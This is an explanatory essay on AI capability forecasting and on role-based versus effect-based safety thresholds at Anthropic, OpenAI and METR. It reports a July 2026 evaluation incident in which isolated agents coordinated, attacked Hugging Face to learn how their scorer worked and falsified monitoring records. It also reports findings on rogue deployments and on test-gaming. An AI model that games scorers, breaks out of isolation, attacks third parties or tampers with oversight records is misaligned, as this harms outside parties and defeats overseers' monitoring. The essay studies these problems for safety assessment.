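Tracking inputs and feedback has produced different forecasts, but so far they have not been shown to be better. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration, but no date or probability to score. Extrapolation has at least passed a small test. Applying METR's seven-month doubling time to the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 gives a forecast of about 3 hours 40 minutes for a model released seven months later. Claude Opus 4.5 came out at about that time and had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is reasonably close given the uncertainty in these measurements.

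As long as companies keep adding researchers and computing at the usual rate, and feedback stays below the threshold, both methods predict roughly steady growth. But if investment in computing slowed sharply, a trend line would not show the slowdown until new results came in, while a forecaster who tracked inputs could predict it. The same applies to an acceleration caused by AI research.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If that acceleration happens, the experts will score better, though both groups thought it unlikely.

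## How the choice of yardstick changes safety analysis

Choosing the wrong milestone can lead safety assessors to approve a dangerous system, not just lead forecasters to predict the wrong date. Assessors need a *threshold*, a level of capability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Some writers on AI safety argue that human level is too high a threshold, because a system could become dangerous long before then, while it is still worse than people at many things. Human level looks like a natural choice because a machine that can do everything people can do can also do all the harm they can.

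### When a missing ability is reassuring

A gap in an AI system's abilities is a sign that the system isn't dangerous yet only if the danger depends on the missing ability and nothing else can take its place. This is easy to overlook because a person who can break into a bank's computers can usually also hold a conversation, plan a holiday and learn a card game.

AI systems often make up for lacking one human skill by using a different one. Deep Blue probably had less feel for a position than Kasparov, but it examined far more moves. KataGo beats Go professionals without noticing when a large ring of stones is in danger, which a Go expert might once have thought impossible. AI skills also improve at different rates, so a system may gain the last skill it needs to cause some kind of harm while it is still worse than people at many skills that the harm doesn't require.

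Robots' trouble with housework is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer network requires no physical work. This limitation matters more for dangers that do involve physical work, though even there a person can do that part, as the novices did in the wet-lab trial.

An inability to resist being shut down is more reassuring. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes the main finding, which is that AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", or copies that run without permission, but couldn't make them very robust if people actively tried to shut them down. A permanent escape would require resisting shutdown, so this weakness is a good reason to think such an escape was unlikely with those models.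 The weakness is not reassuring about harms that take only a few days, and newer models may have less of it.

The argument makes assessors' work harder, because they have to work out which abilities each danger requires, and they may miss some. Using human level as the yardstick avoids this step, since human-level ability is roughly the most a system would need to do any harm that people could do. But a system may become able to do that harm long before it reaches human level, so the warning may come too late.

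Human-level performance does not guarantee a large effect. One machine that was exactly as good as one AI researcher, at the same speed and price, would speed up research no more than another hire. Large effects would come from running thousands of copies, or from skills at which the machine is already far better than people.

### Thresholds for roles and thresholds for effects

A system crosses a *role-based* threshold by matching work that people do or expertise that they have. It crosses an *effect-based* threshold by bringing about a change in the world, such as faster research or a new way to cause mass harm, however it does so.

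OpenAI describes one of its research goals as a role, the "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that it had reached this goal, and defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal is not a limit in a safety policy, but it describes the kind of capability that such policies cover.

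Anthropic has used both types in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company needs stronger safeguards. From March 2025, the policy had one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that month, it rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

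The current research threshold is an effect, reached when AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic clarified that this doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity.

The policy also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. They concern how much a model would help someone using it to produce such weapons, not how it compares with people. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the danger it is concerned about more closely. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Even significant help may therefore not be enough to cross it, because the outcome matters too.

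OpenAI's safety policy also defines capability levels by their effects. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

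OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description does not compare the model with a human baseline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the wording of the levels may change.

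| Threshold | Type | Recent determination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Role | Reached, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's former threshold for entry-level research | Role | Not crossed by Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Anthropic's doubling of AI progress | Effect | Met by the company, but not by Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Effect | Not crossed by Mythos 5, June 2026 |
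| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Effect | Reached by GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

Before anyone relies on an AI system, an assessor can give it an intern's or junior researcher's work to test whether it can fill that role. But the result depends on which interns the system is compared with, how much supervision they get and what counts as finishing the work. The role also changes as people hand parts of it to AI. If junior researchers in 2026 spend their days checking a model's code, matching them means something different from matching the junior researchers of 2024.

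Measuring an AI system's effects gets closer to what people fear than comparing its performance with a person's, and it works however unlike a person the system is. But people can observe an effect only after it has begun. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't always notice faster progress at once and might miss it again.

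METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how long the delay can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later.

### Two answers about the same models

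Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day before the declaration, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

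The difference complicates a policy that people usually apply one model at a time, because the rate of progress depends on Anthropic's researchers, computers and methods as well as its models. A new model could therefore take the company across the threshold even if the same model would have made little difference in a laboratory with fewer chips.

Judging AI models by their roles can lead to different conclusions than judging them by their effects, as the models Anthropic was using internally in the autumn of 2026 show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined their effect on the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.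 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Yet the models couldn't replace the researchers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held that AI could not build its own successor, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An assessor waiting for a machine that could replace Anthropic's best researchers would have seen no reason for alarm, even though the rate of progress had roughly doubled.

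It is less clear whether AI itself had doubled the rate. At the central estimate of 1.9, the rate of progress rose by 90%. If AI caused between half and all of that increase, it multiplied the old rate by 1.45 to 1.9, which is less than a doubling. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives 1.9 to 2.8. The answer also depends on the starting point, because in February the policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year, whereas METR compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025.

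In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

The April clarification turned out to matter a great deal. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. If the threshold had referred to productivity, those answers would have put the company far beyond it. Such self-reports are unreliable, as METR's own trial with programmers showed, but even an accurate figure of 12 could fit with progress only 1.9 times as fast. Suppose that AI speeds up 52% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The time for each advance then falls to

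$$0.48 + \frac{0.52}{12} \approx 0.52$$

of what it was, which makes progress about 1.9 times as fast.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed among themselves on some points, and that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks. So the measured "effect" is a rise in test scores. It is stronger evidence about research than a single exam result would be, but if progress on messier work has been slower, the scores overstate how much overall progress in capabilities has sped up.

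### What training and tests reward

An assessor who treats AI development as an optimisation process focuses on what developers select for rather than whom a system resembles. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be the behaviour the developers wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its guidelines for model behaviour so that models should follow what people intend and not merely their literal instructions. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. An assessor therefore needs to know both the guidelines and how OpenAI scores its models during training.

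A measure also becomes less trustworthy once people select for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a company produces many versions of a program and keeps the one with the best test score. One version in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the test and gets 100%, a score no version can reach without the flaw. If the company tries 10 versions, it has about a 1% chance of picking one that exploits the flaw. With 1,000 versions the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

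None of those programs needs to want anything for this to happen. The flaw was there from the start, and harder selection made the company more likely to find it. A human baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chosen program would look superhuman. METR had this kind of problem with cheating in time-horizon tests.

In July 2026, AI systems being tested looked for such flaws themselves. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart began communicating, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

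Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats that explanation, which came from OpenAI. METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that would grade the agents.

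If the agents had wanted the answers, a company could have protected itself by hiding them better. But many of the agents had no honest way to pass, because unintended faults in the test made their tasks impossible. They had already found a way to produce the answer the scorer would accept, and they went further because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

This is good evidence that the agents' beliefs about what the scorer would reward shaped their behaviour. A comparison with human hackers would have shown how skilled the agents were, but not why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their tasks. Agents also tampered with the monitoring records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

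METR's conclusion has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Motives are also harder to establish than actions. Still, the investigators could read the reasoning of the agents involved in the incident as well as their messages, so they had a better basis for judging it than most outsiders have had for such incidents.

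### Do these systems have goals?

Nobody has shown that language models pursue stable goals, and critics can fairly say that people who talk of optimisation assume this without proof. The agents in July may have been following a pattern from their training that suited one unusual situation. METR itself puts "motives" in quotation marks when it asks companies to investigate such incidents and find out how training produced them.

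Part of the analysis doesn't depend on whether a model has goals. Developers optimise models during training, and flaws in what they reward can cause harm whether or not the trained model searches for anything itself. Research on learned optimisation makes the same distinction between training and a model's own search. An attack that lasts a few days also doesn't require an aim that lasts any longer. The objection is stronger against predictions that a model will hide one purpose for months across many unrelated tasks, and the July incident provides little support for those predictions.

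The agents were also less single-minded than a simple account of optimisation would suggest. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be hard to explain if each agent had pursued only its own score. Some worked together on the solutions that the test's designers had intended. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter points to an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join in.

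One refusal among hundreds did not prevent the attack. An assessor can treat the agents, their shared messages and their software as one system and ask what outcome it tends to reach, without assuming that every part has the same goal. An analyst could instead reply that the agents were maximising the group's score, but that reply is weaker because it is open to Hanson's warning about choosing goals too freely.

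Researchers can then test this explanation of the group's aim by telling a new group of agents that nobody will check their methods. If the original agents cared about the scorer, the new group should put less effort into hiding its methods. If it puts in just as much, that would count against the explanation.

Some safety questions do require a comparison with humans. Whether a cyberattack succeeds, for example, depends on the people defending the network. If an AI system needs four hours to get in and do its damage, it will succeed if the defenders take six hours to find and stop it, and fail if they take two. The relevant baseline is the speed of those defenders, with whatever AI tools they have, and the performance of an average security professional is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's phrase "well-protected systems" already implies such a comparison, because how well a system is protected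 depends partly on the people who look after it.

Control is also a relation between people and machines. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A regulator who adopted such a limit would have to decide whether "people" means individuals, governments or people working with AI systems of their own. If the regulator chose the last, the limit could rise with every new model that people can use, while a limit based on unaided people would stay roughly where it is.

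### What an assessor would measure

These views lead to different tests even when assessors are worried about the same danger.

| Danger | Comparing the system with people | Measuring effects and what tests reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up too much | Share of a researcher's tasks that the system completes alone | Rate of progress, compared with an estimate of the rate without AI |
| Serious cyberattacks | Score compared with that of security professionals | Number of well-protected test networks that it gets into, and the cost of each success |
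| A misleading test result | Score compared with that of experts | Change in score when testers repair flaws or alter the scoring |

The tests in the middle column are usually cheaper and can come earlier. If a system fails at tasks the danger requires, and no substitute is available, an assessor may not need the more expensive tests. If it succeeds, the assessor still doesn't know how large the effect will be, because the tasks left to people may take most of the time.

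Progress without AI is the hardest item in the table to estimate. A company could have some teams work without AI for a few months, but few would accept the delay, and METR's programmers were already reluctant to give up AI for half their tasks. Assessors will mostly have to rely on past trends and on breaking research into steps, as METR did at Anthropic, and the company will decide how much of that evidence to publish.

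Tests for cheating are easier to arrange. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by accident, but an assessor could include some on purpose. An honest system would score zero, either by failing the tasks or by reporting that they can't be done, so the assessor wouldn't need a human baseline. Any pass would mean that the task was flawed or that the system tried to fool the scorer.
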